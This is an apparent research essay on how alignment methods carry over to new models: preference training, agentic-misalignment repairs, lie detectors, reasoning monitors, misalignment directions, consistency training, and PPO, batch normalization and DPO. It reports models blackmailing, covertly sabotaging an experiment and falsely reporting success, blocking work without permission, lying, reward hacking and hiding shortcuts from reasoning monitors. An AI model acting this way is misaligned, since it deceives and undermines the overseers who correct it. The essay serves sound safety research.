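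Debate researchers have tried to borrow the trapdoor from cryptography. For example, anyone who multiplies two large primes knows the factors of the result, but nobody else can easily find them. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers letting Bob, the second debater, build problems like this to test Alice. If Alice breaks a question into subproblems and says they are solvable, Bob can give her similar ones whose answers he already knows. If Alice had hidden her error among subproblems that nobody can solve, she would fail the test. The post gives examples where this works and others where it doesn't, and the later protocols dealt with obfuscated arguments in other ways.

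A proof that honest play wins in debate is useful only if training produces a model that plays honestly. Cryptography doesn't have this problem, because the sender and receiver run software that people wrote, and only the attacker is unknown.

Scale is also a problem. An AI system's shortcuts may expand into many more steps when people have to follow them, and the theory counts this as efficient as long as the expansion is polynomial. But if a model needs a million steps and the version that people can judge needs the square of that, the debaters face a trillion steps.

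The human judge fits the comparison with cryptography even less well. Debate theory treats human judgement as an oracle, a source that answers any question in one step. In the post's example, a researcher asks an AI to review the evidence on caffeine and learning, and the oracle decides whether each study has clear methodological flaws. The theorem guarantees the result that unlimited human judgement would have given, whether or not that judgement is sound. Repeating a debate can correct for the judge's occasional mistakes, but not for errors that people make consistently. Cryptographers who lose confidence in one hard problem can switch to another, but if people turn out to be poor judges of the final claims, the main alternative is to let AI systems judge them, which requires showing that those systems are reliable.

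## How empirically tuned methods have fared on newer models

Empirically tuned methods don't come with a list of assumptions to check, so the best evidence of how they age is their results on later models. Preference-based training has the longest record.

### Preference-based training since 2017

In 2017 a team from OpenAI and DeepMind that included Paul Christiano and Jan Leike showed people pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot and asked which clip came closer to a backflip. After about 900 answers, the robot could do one. The team had trained a reward model to give each clip a score, *r*, on the assumption that people choose clip A over clip B with probability

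P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

If A scores one point higher than B, the formula predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the actual choices. The formula describes how people choose, but it doesn't guarantee that they choose wisely or that a system with high scores will behave well. The method therefore relies on an informal argument that people can recognise good behaviour more easily than they can define it.

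OpenAI applied the approach to GPT-3 in 2022, and it soon became the standard way to turn a language model into a chatbot. Few alignment methods have been used for so long or on such different systems.

Preference-based training has lasted mostly as a general idea, which is to train on judgements of a system's output instead of on a hand-written formula. Developers collect new comparisons and train new reward models as their models change. AI systems now make many of the judgements, and in DeepSeek-V4's case they do so without a conventional reward model. The method therefore has a good record of working again after developers update it, but there is almost no evidence of how long an old reward model keeps working, because developers rarely leave one in place.

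A method can also stay in use after other parts of training have begun to produce the effect it was meant to have. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* reports that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties seem to come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning rather than later stages such as reinforcement learning. The researchers had not expected this, and they warn that it may not hold for other models or future versions of Gemini. If it does hold, the long use of preference-based training is weaker evidence of its effect on safety than it seems.

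Reward models can also become outdated as AI systems take on new kinds of work. Kutasov and colleagues wanted to train on examples of an AI agent resisting the temptation to do something unethical. Selecting the best examples with Anthropic's preference model worked even less well than having a language model remove those where the agent gave in. They think the preference model of the time was poor at judging what an agent should do in such situations.

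### Safety training that stopped at chat

Empirically tuned methods lost effect most clearly when models began to work as agents, as Claude 4 did after safety training that was mostly chat. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic produced a similar failure on purpose in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They taught a model about ways to cheat and trained it on real coding tasks, where it learned to use them. The model also began to attempt sabotage and cooperate with malicious users. Safety training with ordinary chat prompts made it behave well in chat-like tests, but it still misbehaved in agentic tasks. More varied safety training was one of three remedies that worked.

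Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often in a test scenario when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. They suggest that the model treated the scenario as the opening of a drama and continued it the way science fiction often does. Its good conduct depended partly on the character it played in chat, which may help explain why chat data had not been enough.

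They also tried a remedy that took very little work, adding descriptions of software tools and more varied operator instructions to existing chat exercises. The user's requests stayed the same, and the tools were of no use for them. Even so, misbehaviour in the agentic tests fell faster than with the original exercises. The difference was small, but it suggests that how well the original data worked depended on something as incidental as whether the prompt mentioned tools.

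Anthropic's full repair has a better record. Leike's *Alignment is not solved* describes the repair as some supervised examples, reinforcement learning prompts and synthetic data for the reward model. The misbehaviour fell to essentially zero with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 and was still at that level in January 2026. In the summer of 2026, Lynch and colleagues wrote that later Claude system cards also reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests.

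However, Anthropic changed the repair between models. Kutasov and colleagues say that Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 were the only released models it trained on scenarios resembling the test. From Opus 4.5 onwards, the company used broader material, such as documents about Claude's principles. The run of near-zero scores therefore covers at least two methods. The methods also differed in quality. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 both did well on the blackmail test, but Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved far more often in situations unlike its training scenarios.

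The release dates give a rough idea of how much effort the recovery took. A model that passed the test came four months after Claude 4, and one with the broader repair came six months after Claude 4. Leike notes that models from OpenAI and Google became better behaved at around the same time, so some of the improvement may have had causes common to the companies. The experiments on smaller Claude models are better evidence that the new data mattered, because they compared training with and without it.

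New scenarios show how far the repair extends. In one, Lynch and colleagues had each model play a research agent at an AI company. The agent has objected to an experiment because it might affect the welfare of AI models, but the team has decided to go ahead anyway. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs, 11 times in secret. In one run, it replaced a crucial file with zeros and reported that everything had gone well.

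None of the five Claude models in this test interfered in secret in any of the 100 runs, but some blocked or changed the experiment without permission and then told the team. How often they did this varied a lot, from 8 of 20 runs for Opus 4.5 to 13 for Opus 4.6, 2 for Opus 4.7 and 5 for Opus 4.8. Lynch and colleagues warn that 20 runs are too few to rank models. They also developed the scenario largely by trying it on Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so it may be worse at exposing the faults of other models.

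### Teaching reasons and teaching cases

The broader material grew out of a comparison between two kinds of examples for teaching good conduct. Examples that included the model's ethical reasoning worked far better than those that only showed it behaving well. Kutasov and colleagues reduced misbehaviour to about 1% by using nearly three times as many examples with reasoning.

They then got the same result from 3 million tokens of data that looked nothing like the test, compared with 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios. In each conversation in the smaller dataset, a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma and the model gives a thoughtful answer. The model has no tools, and nobody threatens to shut it down. Training on this dataset also led to better behaviour in a broader audit.

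However, the success of teaching reasons depended on carefully tuned answers. Claude Sonnet 4 had drafted the answers in the conversations about ethics, then rewritten them to follow the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes how Claude should behave. When the researchers left out the rewriting, misbehaviour was 19%, hardly better than the 22% without any of this training.

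This result is not evidence that theoretically grounded methods last longer. The training data contains reasons for a model to behave well, and a model could learn excellent reasons through a process that nobody understands. A theory of the method would explain why training on those reasons changes behaviour in other situations, and when it would stop doing so.

Kutasov and colleagues have part of such a theory, because they tested the idea that Claude 4's safety data had a gap. They expected documents about the constitution to work for much the same reasons as the advice dataset, and training on a large set of these documents and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. But they don't know whether the stories had to show healthy ways of thinking, as many did, or any stories about kind AIs would have worked. They also have no systematic evidence on how the methods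 scale to larger models. The theory made their search for good data more efficient, but they can't yet use it to predict when the data will stop working.

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team is less hopeful. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier Anthropic results, which show that some datasets generalise much better than others. But those experiments used Claude Sonnet 4 and smaller models, and Lindsey still considered narrow effects common seven months later.

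### Lie detectors on stronger models

Lie detectors have improved with stronger models in one respect. Cooney and colleagues compared four of them:

- A language model, GPT-5.5 Pro, reads the other model's written reasoning and answer and judges whether it lied.
- An answer probe reads the model's activations while it gives its answer.
- A follow-up probe asks the model whether it lied and reads the activations at its reply.
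- A classifier asks 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions and looks at how likely the model was to say yes to each.

They first told 31 open models, with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, to answer trivia questions either honestly or falsely. All four detectors tended to work better on more capable models. The rank correlation between detector accuracy and a general index of model capability was between 0.41 and 0.71, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly.

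This is good news for the techniques, but it isn't evidence of retained effect, because the researchers retrained the two probes and the classifier for every model. Their results for successive models from the same developer are also less encouraging than the overall trend. The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it clears. Guessing would score 0.5.

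| Older and newer model | Answer probe | Follow-up probe | Reader of the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B → Qwen3.5-4B | 0.64 → 0.89 | 0.68 → 0.82 | 0.85 → 0.92 |
| Qwen3.5-27B → Qwen3.6-27B | 0.95 → 0.84 | 0.93 → 0.88 | 0.97 → 0.95 |
| GLM-4.7 → GLM-5 | 0.95 → 0.94 | 0.93 → 0.90 | 0.98 → 0.98 |
| GLM-5 → GLM-5.1 | 0.94 → 0.91 | 0.90 → 0.89 | 0.98 → 0.98 |
| Kimi K2.5 → Kimi K2.6 | 0.89 → 0.84 | 0.78 → 0.73 | 0.99 → 0.98 |
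| MiniMax-M2 → MiniMax-M2.7 | 0.72 → 0.83 | 0.74 → 0.84 | 0.74 → 0.86 |

On the newer model, both probes improved where they had done badly before and got worse where they had done well. Some of these differences are too small to mean much, but the answer probe fell from 0.95 to 0.84 between two versions of Qwen, a large drop for a probe that had just been fitted to the new version.

The best training data for the probe also differed between those two versions, so data chosen by testing on the older model would have been the worse choice for the newer one. A more varied set of examples lowered the answer probe's accuracy on Qwen3.5-27B from 0.95 to 0.82 but raised it on Qwen3.6-27B from 0.84 to 0.92.

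### Lie detectors on models trained to lie

A model that lies on instruction may be easier to catch than one that learned to lie in training. To test this, Cooney and colleagues trained 13 model organisms, all based on Qwen3.5-27B or Qwen3.6-27B. One set of models assume the user is a woman. When translating "I went to the bakery" into French, they use the feminine form, but they deny knowing the user's gender if asked. Others deliberately answer mathematics questions incorrectly when asked in English.

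The probes and the classifier did much worse on these models, even though the researchers had again trained them from scratch for each model. The last column shows how much of each detector's advantage over guessing remained.

| Detector | Median balanced accuracy on prompted lies | On trained lies | Advantage retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 6% |
| Follow-up probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 48% |
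| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0% |

GPT-5.5 Pro scored highest, at 0.82, but the comparison favoured it. To make sure the models knew they were lying, the researchers kept only cases where the written reasoning showed that they did, and GPT-5.5 Pro reads that reasoning.

The drops had different causes. Cooney and colleagues instructed an ordinary Qwen3.5-27B to keep the same secret about the user's gender, without training it to do so. The follow-up probe scored 0.85 on this model, so the training seems to have weakened the probe on this secret. The answer probe and the unrelated questions were close to chance even without that training, so they had apparently never worked on this kind of lie, a failure that had not shown up on the trivia questions.

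The answer probe also lost some accuracy because the researchers had set its alarm threshold using ordinary requests, and that threshold was wrong for these models. The probe's AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, fell from 0.91 to 0.75, so the probe still usually scored lies higher than honest answers. Moving the threshold would recover some accuracy, but that requires known lies from the new model, which developers seldom have.

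The inflated detection rate that Cooney and colleagues corrected also came from a threshold, which the original code had set using scores for single tokens instead of whole answers. A detector's reported accuracy can therefore depend heavily on one setting.

### Reading a model's written reasoning

Reading the model's reasoning worked best in both tests, and this method has worked better on newer models. On prompted lies, GPT-5.5 Pro scored between 0.52 and 0.60 on Llama 3.3 and three older Gemma models, which do not write out separate reasoning before they answer. It scored at least 0.74 on every other model. This method can work only if models continue to write down what they are doing.

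Training can change that by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any released model.

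Over the course of training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. Someone who counted only the words would have wrongly concluded that the model was behaving better. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without pressure on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant.

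A monitor that caught every shortcut the model mentioned in its reasoning would have caught 88.8% of all shortcuts at the start and 63.6% at the end, or about 72% of its initial rate. If the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 at the end, the number missed would have roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46.

Google cites the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. No theorem shows that reading a model's reasoning will keep working, but developers know that it depends partly on avoiding such penalties. That explanation helps a tuned method last because developers can try to preserve a condition it needs.

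Newer models may also differ in important ways that people don't know about. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is better than any other current model at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. People did not know this when Google released it, because the benchmark for this ability did not yet exist. A model with this ability could in principle leave incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning even if no penalty had taught it to.

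### Directions that do not carry over

Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. Some researchers studying it hoped to find a sign of misalignment shared by many models. Subtracting the average activations of a normal model from those of a misaligned one gives a misalignment direction. In 2025 Anna Soligo and colleagues reported that models trained on different kinds of bad advice had very similar directions. If this held generally, developers could find the direction once and use it to detect or reduce misalignment in other models.

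Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that the similarity between directions depended on the format of the training data. Their measure, cosine similarity, is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In the Olmo model, it was 0.77 between the directions for bad medical advice and risky financial advice, but −0.04 between those for medical advice and insecure code. In Qwen, rewriting the medical advice as computer code reduced the similarity to 0.46, even though the content was the same.

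Removing the wrong direction can make a model misbehave more. In the model trained on bad medical advice, removing the medical direction reduced misbehaviour, but removing the direction the researchers had found with insecure code increased it. A developer who had tested the method only on models trained with advice would have had no warning of this increase.

Moving a direction between model families is harder still. In *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (Syed, 2026), four small models from different families were trained on the same insecure code and began putting code into answers unrelated to programming. Subtracting a model's own direction reduced the number of such answers by 21 to 51 out of 115. In three of the four families, random directions of the same size had much less effect, so the direction itself seemed to matter.

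Syed then fitted a linear map to translate directions from one model family to another. In six of the twelve pairings, the translated direction reduced the number of answers with stray code by 13 to 46, but random or perpendicular directions of the same size did about as well. The models were apparently sensitive to almost any disturbance. Without this control, Syed could easily have concluded, wrongly, that the method had survived a change of architecture.

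Li and colleagues found that, across models, the closer a new prompt was to the harmful training data, the worse the model later behaved on it. They measured this distance in the activations of the original model, before any harmful training. The average rank correlation between distance and misbehaviour was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Developers have to measure the distances again for each model, but the same procedure worked each time. Similarly, the method for building a lie-detector probe carries over to new models more easily than a finished probe does.

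### A method that helps one model and harms another

Consistency training teaches a model to give the same answer to related prompts. For example, a developer asks a model for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 and records its answer. The developer then trains the model to give the same answer when a user wrongly adds that the answer is probably 14. The model provides its own training answers, so nobody has to write correct ones.

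*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) tested seven consistency training methods on 108 model organisms with four kinds of fault. The organisms were made from seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The last column of the table covers the method that makes a model's activations consistent, as well as its answers.

| Fault | Share of runs in which it became less common | Average change with activation consistency, in percentage points |
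|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | −55.2 |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −17.2 |
| Reliance on misleading patterns in data | 50% | +9.5 |
| Sycophancy (agreeing with users' mistakes) | 25% | +18.8 |

Consistency training nearly always reduced reward hacking but usually made sycophancy worse. Africa and Mani suggest that it strengthens whatever a model already does reliably. Their sycophantic models gave much the same validation and praise each time, while the reward-hacking models used many different tricks.

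This would also explain why earlier researchers found that consistency training reduced sycophancy. They started with normal models, whose answers to neutral prompts were usually fine. Africa and Mani used models that were already sycophantic, so the models' own answers were bad examples to train on. The method's results depend on how the model already behaves, which can change with every generation.

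The effect of consistency training also depended heavily on earlier training. It increased sycophancy by 19.8 percentage points on average in the base versions of Llama, but hardly changed it in the post-trained versions. Africa and Mani credit preference-based training with preventing the increase. This is some evidence that preference-based training is still useful, at least in these models.

Size may even reverse the effect. In the 70-billion-parameter models, consistency training eliminated emergent misalignment but increased reward hacking, which it had mostly reduced in smaller models. Each set-up was run only once at this size, so the increase may not replicate. If it does, a developer who chose the method for its results on a small model would have increased reward hacking in a larger one.

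Africa and Mani also proved that methods that select the highest-scoring of several answers make a fault more common if higher-scoring answers are more likely to show it, and less common if they are less likely to. But in most of their experiments the scores had little to do with the fault, and training on a single answer, with no selection, often worked at least as well. The theorem was correct but did not explain most of their results. It was still useful as a check, because it showed that they needed to look for another cause.

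### What the surviving methods have in common

People repaired every tuned method that kept working across several model generations. They gathered new data for preference-based training and refitted probes, and Anthropic replaced its first repair for agentic misalignment with a broader one. The clearest effect that lasted without retuning was within a single model, where the benefit of training on documents about Claude's principles survived later reinforcement learning. This is encouraging, but a new model generation usually changes much more than one further stage of training does.

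Repairs worked best when people could see the failure. Blackmail is easy to recognise in a transcript, so Anthropic could try many datasets and keep the best. A model's beliefs are much harder to observe. Cooney and colleagues had to build models whose reasoning revealed their beliefs before they could measure how well a detector worked. Refitting the detectors did not restore their accuracy.

Breadth also seems to help tuned methods carry over to new conditions. Chat data worked in chat, and directions found with one format of bad data worked for models trained on that format. But the advice conversations reduced misbehaviour in situations that looked quite different from them. They are the best evidence here that this can happen, although Kutasov and colleagues chose them partly because they did well on those same tests.

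The record probably makes tuned methods look better than they are. Developers keep repairing the methods that are worth repairing and drop the rest, often without publishing anything about them. This hardly matters for an ordinary product, since a developer needs only a few methods that work, but it matters more for a detector or safeguard kept for an emergency. None of these studies left a tuned method unchanged for several model generations and measured how much of its effect remained.

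## When a method works for a reason other than its stated theory

The argument for theoretically grounded methods depends on the explanation behind a method being true and complete. A developer with the wrong explanation will check the wrong conditions before moving the method to a new model. It therefore helps to distinguish a stated explanation, which the method's designers give for its success, from a tested explanation, which has survived an experiment that could have refuted it.

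Few people have run such experiments on alignment methods, but researchers have run them on several standard machine learning techniques. Two of these, proximal policy optimization and direct preference optimization, are also common ways to train language models on human preferences.

### The clip in proximal policy optimization

Reinforcement learning improves a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each situation. The program tries out its current policy and makes the actions that turned out better than expected more likely. The results are a reliable guide only to policies close to the one that produced them, so a large change can make the policy worse even when the data seem to support it. Trust region policy optimization (TRPO), from 2015, therefore limits how much the action probabilities can change from each policy to the next, as measured by KL divergence.

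That limit is expensive to compute. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), from 2017, replaced it with something simpler. Let ρ be an action's new probability divided by its old one, and let *A* be the action's advantage, meaning how much better it turned out than expected. PPO maximises the average of

min(ρ*A*, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)*A*)

where "clip" replaces any ρ outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of that range. Suppose ε is 0.2 and a good action has a probability of 50%. The objective rises as the action becomes more likely, but only until its probability reaches 60%. For a bad action, there is nothing to gain from going below 40%. According to the stated account, this clipping keeps each policy near the last one, as TRPO's limit did, and is the main reason PPO outperforms TRPO.

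In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) noticed that the standard PPO software contained nine other changes that the original PPO paper barely mentioned or left out, such as rescaling rewards and lowering the learning rate (the size of each training step) during training. The TRPO software used for comparison had none of these changes. Engstrom and colleagues tested both algorithms with and without them on three simulated walking robots, training at least 80 agents for each average.

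| Algorithm | Extras | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Yes | 3292 | 2513 | 806 |
| PPO | No | 2735 | 2142 | 674 |
| TRPO | Yes | 3050 | 2466 | 1030 |
| TRPO | No | 2791 | 2043 | 586 |
| PPO without clipping | Yes, retuned | 2867 | 2371 | 831 |

PPO with the extras was usually compared with TRPO without them, and PPO led by 501 points on Walker2d, 470 on Hopper and 220 on Humanoid. When neither algorithm had the extras, PPO trailed by 56 points on Walker2d and led by only 99 on Hopper and 88 on Humanoid. When both had them, TRPO was clearly better on Humanoid.

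Clipping also didn't reliably keep ρ within the limit, which the account required. At the start of each update, every ρ equals 1, so the first step is the same as without clipping and can go well past the limit. After that, clipping removes the incentive to go further but doesn't pull the policy back. In the Humanoid experiments, the largest ratios regularly exceeded the limit. The policies did stay close together in KL divergence, but the extras affected how that divergence changed during training.

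Clipping may still help somewhat. PPO without clipping matched ordinary PPO on Humanoid but scored 13% lower on Walker2d, even after the researchers searched for the extras that worked best without clipping. The experiments used small networks controlling simulated robots, so they don't show how much clipping matters in a language model. Still, anyone who had copied only the published formula would have lost much of the benefit.

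PPO nevertheless became the usual algorithm for preference-based training of language models. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (Sinha, Garg and colleagues, 2026) still includes it among the six methods it compares. But many developers have looked for alternatives because PPO is unstable and takes a lot of compute. One alternative, group relative policy optimization, keeps the clipped ratio but scores each answer relative to other answers to the same prompt.

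### Batch normalization and its disputed explanation

Batch normalization, introduced in 2015, makes neural networks train faster and more reliably. It rescales each activation (an intermediate value in the network) to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across a batch of training examples. If an activation has the values 2, 4 and 6 in a batch of three, they become roughly −1.2, 0 and 1.2. The network then applies a scale and shift that it learns during training.

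Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy, who invented batch normalization, argued that each layer of a neural network has to learn from inputs that keep changing, because the layers before it are learning too. They called this internal covariate shift and thought batch normalization helped by reducing it. The explanation was intuitive, and most researchers accepted it.

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, tested the theory that batch normalization works by reducing shifts in the distribution of each layer's inputs. They trained an image classifier with batch normalization and reintroduced the shift by adding random noise to the normalized activations. The noise had a different mean and variance at every step, so each layer's inputs were less stable than in a network with no normalization. The noisy network still trained almost as well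 as the one with ordinary batch normalization, and much better than the unnormalized network. When they added the same amount of noise to the unnormalized network, it failed to train.

Santurkar and colleagues also measured how much the best adjustment to one layer changes when the earlier layers are updated, in case the mean and variance of the inputs were the wrong thing to measure. Networks with batch normalization had as much of this kind of shift as networks without it, and often more.

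They proposed instead that batch normalization makes the loss, the error that training tries to reduce, vary more smoothly as the weights change. The direction of improvement then stays accurate over a longer distance, so training can safely take larger steps. They measured this smoothness and proved that batch normalization increases it under some conditions. They also found that other ways of rescaling activations worked about as well, even though these made the inputs shift more. That result is hard to explain if batch normalization works by stabilizing inputs.

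This refuted the old account more firmly than it established the new one. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) suggests that batch normalization helps partly because it lets training adjust the length and direction of the weights separately. *Graphs for deep learning representations* (2020) describes another proposal, in which batch normalization initially steers signals through fewer blocks of a residual network, making the network act like a shallower one. These explanations may all be partly right.

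None of this did much to change how people used the method. By 2018 most deep learning models used batch normalization by default, and it is still common in networks that process images. Anyone could train a network with and without it and see the difference, so users did not need to know why it worked.

### Deriving direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) has a much more precise basis. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) aimed to get the result of reinforcement learning from human preferences without training a separate reward model and running reinforcement learning on it. In the formulas below, *x* is a prompt, *y* an answer, *r* its reward and π(*y*|*x*) the probability that the model gives that answer. The reference model, π_ref, is the model before preference training.

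1. The aim is to find the model that maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model: E[*r*(*x*,*y*)] − β KL(π‖π_ref). The number β sets the strength of the penalty.
2. The best possible model is π\*(*y*|*x*) = π_ref(*y*|*x*) exp(*r*(*x*,*y*)/β) / *Z*(*x*). Here *Z*(*x*) is whatever number makes the probabilities of all answers add up to 1.
3. Solving for the reward gives *r*(*x*,*y*) = β log(π\*(*y*|*x*)/π_ref(*y*|*x*)) + β log *Z*(*x*).
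4. The formula that reward models use to predict human choices depends only on the difference between the two rewards. *Z*(*x*) is the same for both answers, so it cancels.

This leaves a formula that predicts people's choices from the model's own probabilities. For a preferred answer *y_w* and a rejected answer *y_l*, the predicted probability of the choice is

σ(β log(π(*y_w*|*x*)/π_ref(*y_w*|*x*)) − β log(π(*y_l*|*x*)/π_ref(*y_l*|*x*)))

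where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*z*)). DPO adjusts the model until these predictions fit the recorded choices. Rafailov and colleagues describe each update as making preferred answers more likely and rejected answers less likely.

### When preferred answers become less likely

DPO training often lowers the probability of both the preferred and the rejected answer. Suppose each starts at 10%, and training reduces the preferred answer to 5% and the rejected one to 1%. The preferred answer has lost half its probability and the rejected one has lost nine tenths. With β at 1, the formula's predicted chance that people choose the preferred answer rises from 50% to 83%, so training has gone well by DPO's own measure. The 14 percentage points that the two answers lost have moved to answers that nobody compared.

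The derivation doesn't rule this out because *Z*(*x*) cancels in step 4. That was the only term that tied the reward of one answer to the probabilities of all the others, and without it the training objective depends only on the difference between two answers' rewards. If people had compared every possible answer, these differences would determine every probability, but a real dataset usually has two answers per prompt out of an astronomical number. The algebra is correct, but it doesn't imply the natural reading that preferred answers become more likely. Even the ideal model in step 2 makes a preferred answer less likely than it was before training if enough other answers are better still.

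Razin, Malladi and colleagues studied where the lost probability goes in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024). They trained small open models on a single prompt with one-word answers. Training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" often made "Yes" much more likely. The two negative words have similar internal representations, so an update based on the difference between them cancels much of the meaning they share. The remainder can point towards an unrelated or opposite word.

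The same thing happened in safety training. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers being compared were refusals, much like "No" and "Never". Training lowered the probability of the preferred refusal and shifted some of that probability to answers that complied.

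Researchers had already offered several explanations for the falling probabilities. Some of DPO's inventors argued in *From r to Q* (2024) that the fall is expected when developers first fine-tune the reference model on the preferred answers, as is common practice. Others blamed limited model capacity or interference between many training examples. But Razin and colleagues also saw the fall without that initial fine-tuning, and with only one training example, so none of these causes is necessary.

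They then derived a score for how similar two answers are inside the model and used it to predict which data would make preferred answers less likely. They sorted a large preference dataset by this score, took groups of 512 comparisons from five points along the ranking and trained a model on each group. For every model they tried, the higher a group's score, the more probability the preferred answers lost. The edit distance between the two answers, which earlier researchers had suggested as a warning sign, predicted almost nothing. Training on only the 5% of refusal data with the lowest scores raised refusal rates instead of lowering them.

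Step 2 of the derivation is also weaker than it looks, because it assumes that the model can represent any set of probabilities, and a real network has far fewer parameters than there are possible answers. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) uses a toy model to show that this limit can matter even with unlimited, error-free data. Three answers, A, B and C, have rewards of 2, 3 and 1 and start out equally likely. The model has a single adjustable number, and raising it makes A more likely and B less likely.

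If most of the comparisons are between A and C, DPO fits people's preference for A by raising this number, and B, the best answer, becomes the least likely. Raising it from 0 to 0.5, for example, lowers the average reward from 2 to about 1.88. Ordinary reinforcement learning with the correct rewards would not reduce the average. The toy model is far simpler than a language model, but it shows that the result can depend on which answers people compared.

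In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the broader claim that DPO and reinforcement learning have the same objective only if the reference model is good enough. Suppose the reference model is 100 times as likely to give the worse of two answers, and the difference in reward raises the better answer's odds sevenfold. The model in step 2 still gives the worse answer about 14 times as often. DPO can therefore appear to make progress while the model keeps preferring bad answers. But by the paper's own equations, ideal reinforcement learning would lead to the same ranking, so this looks more like a limit both methods share than a difference between them.

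DPO is still widely used in 2026, mostly because it is simple and takes little compute. Developers have modified it to fix its problems, for example by adding a term that rewards the model for reproducing preferred answers. Razin and colleagues note that DPO has often improved how well models follow instructions, so the lost probability likely goes to equally good answers much of the time. DPO also still needs tuning, because the best value of β depends on the model and the data, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

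The effects of such methods can also vary widely between models. Sinha and colleagues applied DPO and five other methods to three small models and had GPT-5.4-mini grade the results out of 10. DPO changed the average grade by less than 0.2 on each model. ORPO, a related method that combines preference training with supervised fine-tuning, lowered the average grade from 4.84 to 4.70 on SmolLM3 but from 6.33 to 2.12 on Llama 3.2.

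### How often improvements carry over

PPO, batch normalization and DPO are famous successes, so they can't show how often a promising idea fails outside its original setting. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang, Chung and colleagues, 2021) provides a better base rate. It tested more than 40 published changes to the transformer, the standard architecture for language models, in one codebase with the same data and mostly the same training settings.

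Most of the changes did not meaningfully improve the model. Those that helped were usually small, made the model larger or slower, or were developed in the codebase that Narang and colleagues used. The last group suggests that some published gains depended on software details that the inventors did not report, as with PPO.

The team checked whether coding errors or poor tuning could explain the result. They asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the code, and all six who replied confirmed it was correct. They also tried 25 new configurations of the Universal Transformer, a design that applies the same layer repeatedly. Only two improved on its first result, and neither matched the ordinary transformer.

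*Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with 19 newer changes and a 1.2-billion-parameter model. Six changes appeared to improve accuracy on 12 benchmarks, and six appeared to reduce it. After correction for the number of changes tested, only two of the improvements remained statistically significant.

One of the two, HybridNorm, then failed at 3 billion parameters. All three training attempts broke down at about the same point. HybridNorm applies part of its normalization after a layer's computation instead of before it. Researchers had known since 2020 that this can make activations grow unstable in deeper networks, and the larger model had 28 layers instead of 24. Researchers could have predicted the failure from this, but Zhao and colleagues applied the explanation only afterwards.

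The other results at 3 billion parameters were more encouraging. All seven of the promising changes that finished training still beat the unmodified model, though their ranking changed a lot. But Zhao and colleagues trained the unmodified model only once at this size, and an unlucky run would have made all seven look good.

Neither team sorted the changes by how well anyone understood them, so these results can't show whether theory makes a change more likely to last. They do show that a plausible reason and a good score in one setting are weak evidence that a change will work in another. Even so, RMS normalization (a simpler relative of batch normalization) and the activation function SwiGLU both did well in 2021 and are now standard in open language models. Noam Shazeer, who introduced SwiGLU, offered no explanation for its success and jokingly credited divine benevolence.

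### Settings that carry over by design

Maximal update parametrization (μP) is the best example of a theory that improves transfer. The best learning rate for a narrow network is usually wrong for a wide one, and searching again at full size can be extremely expensive. In 2021, Greg Yang and colleagues proposed μP, which gives rules for converting settings from one width to another.

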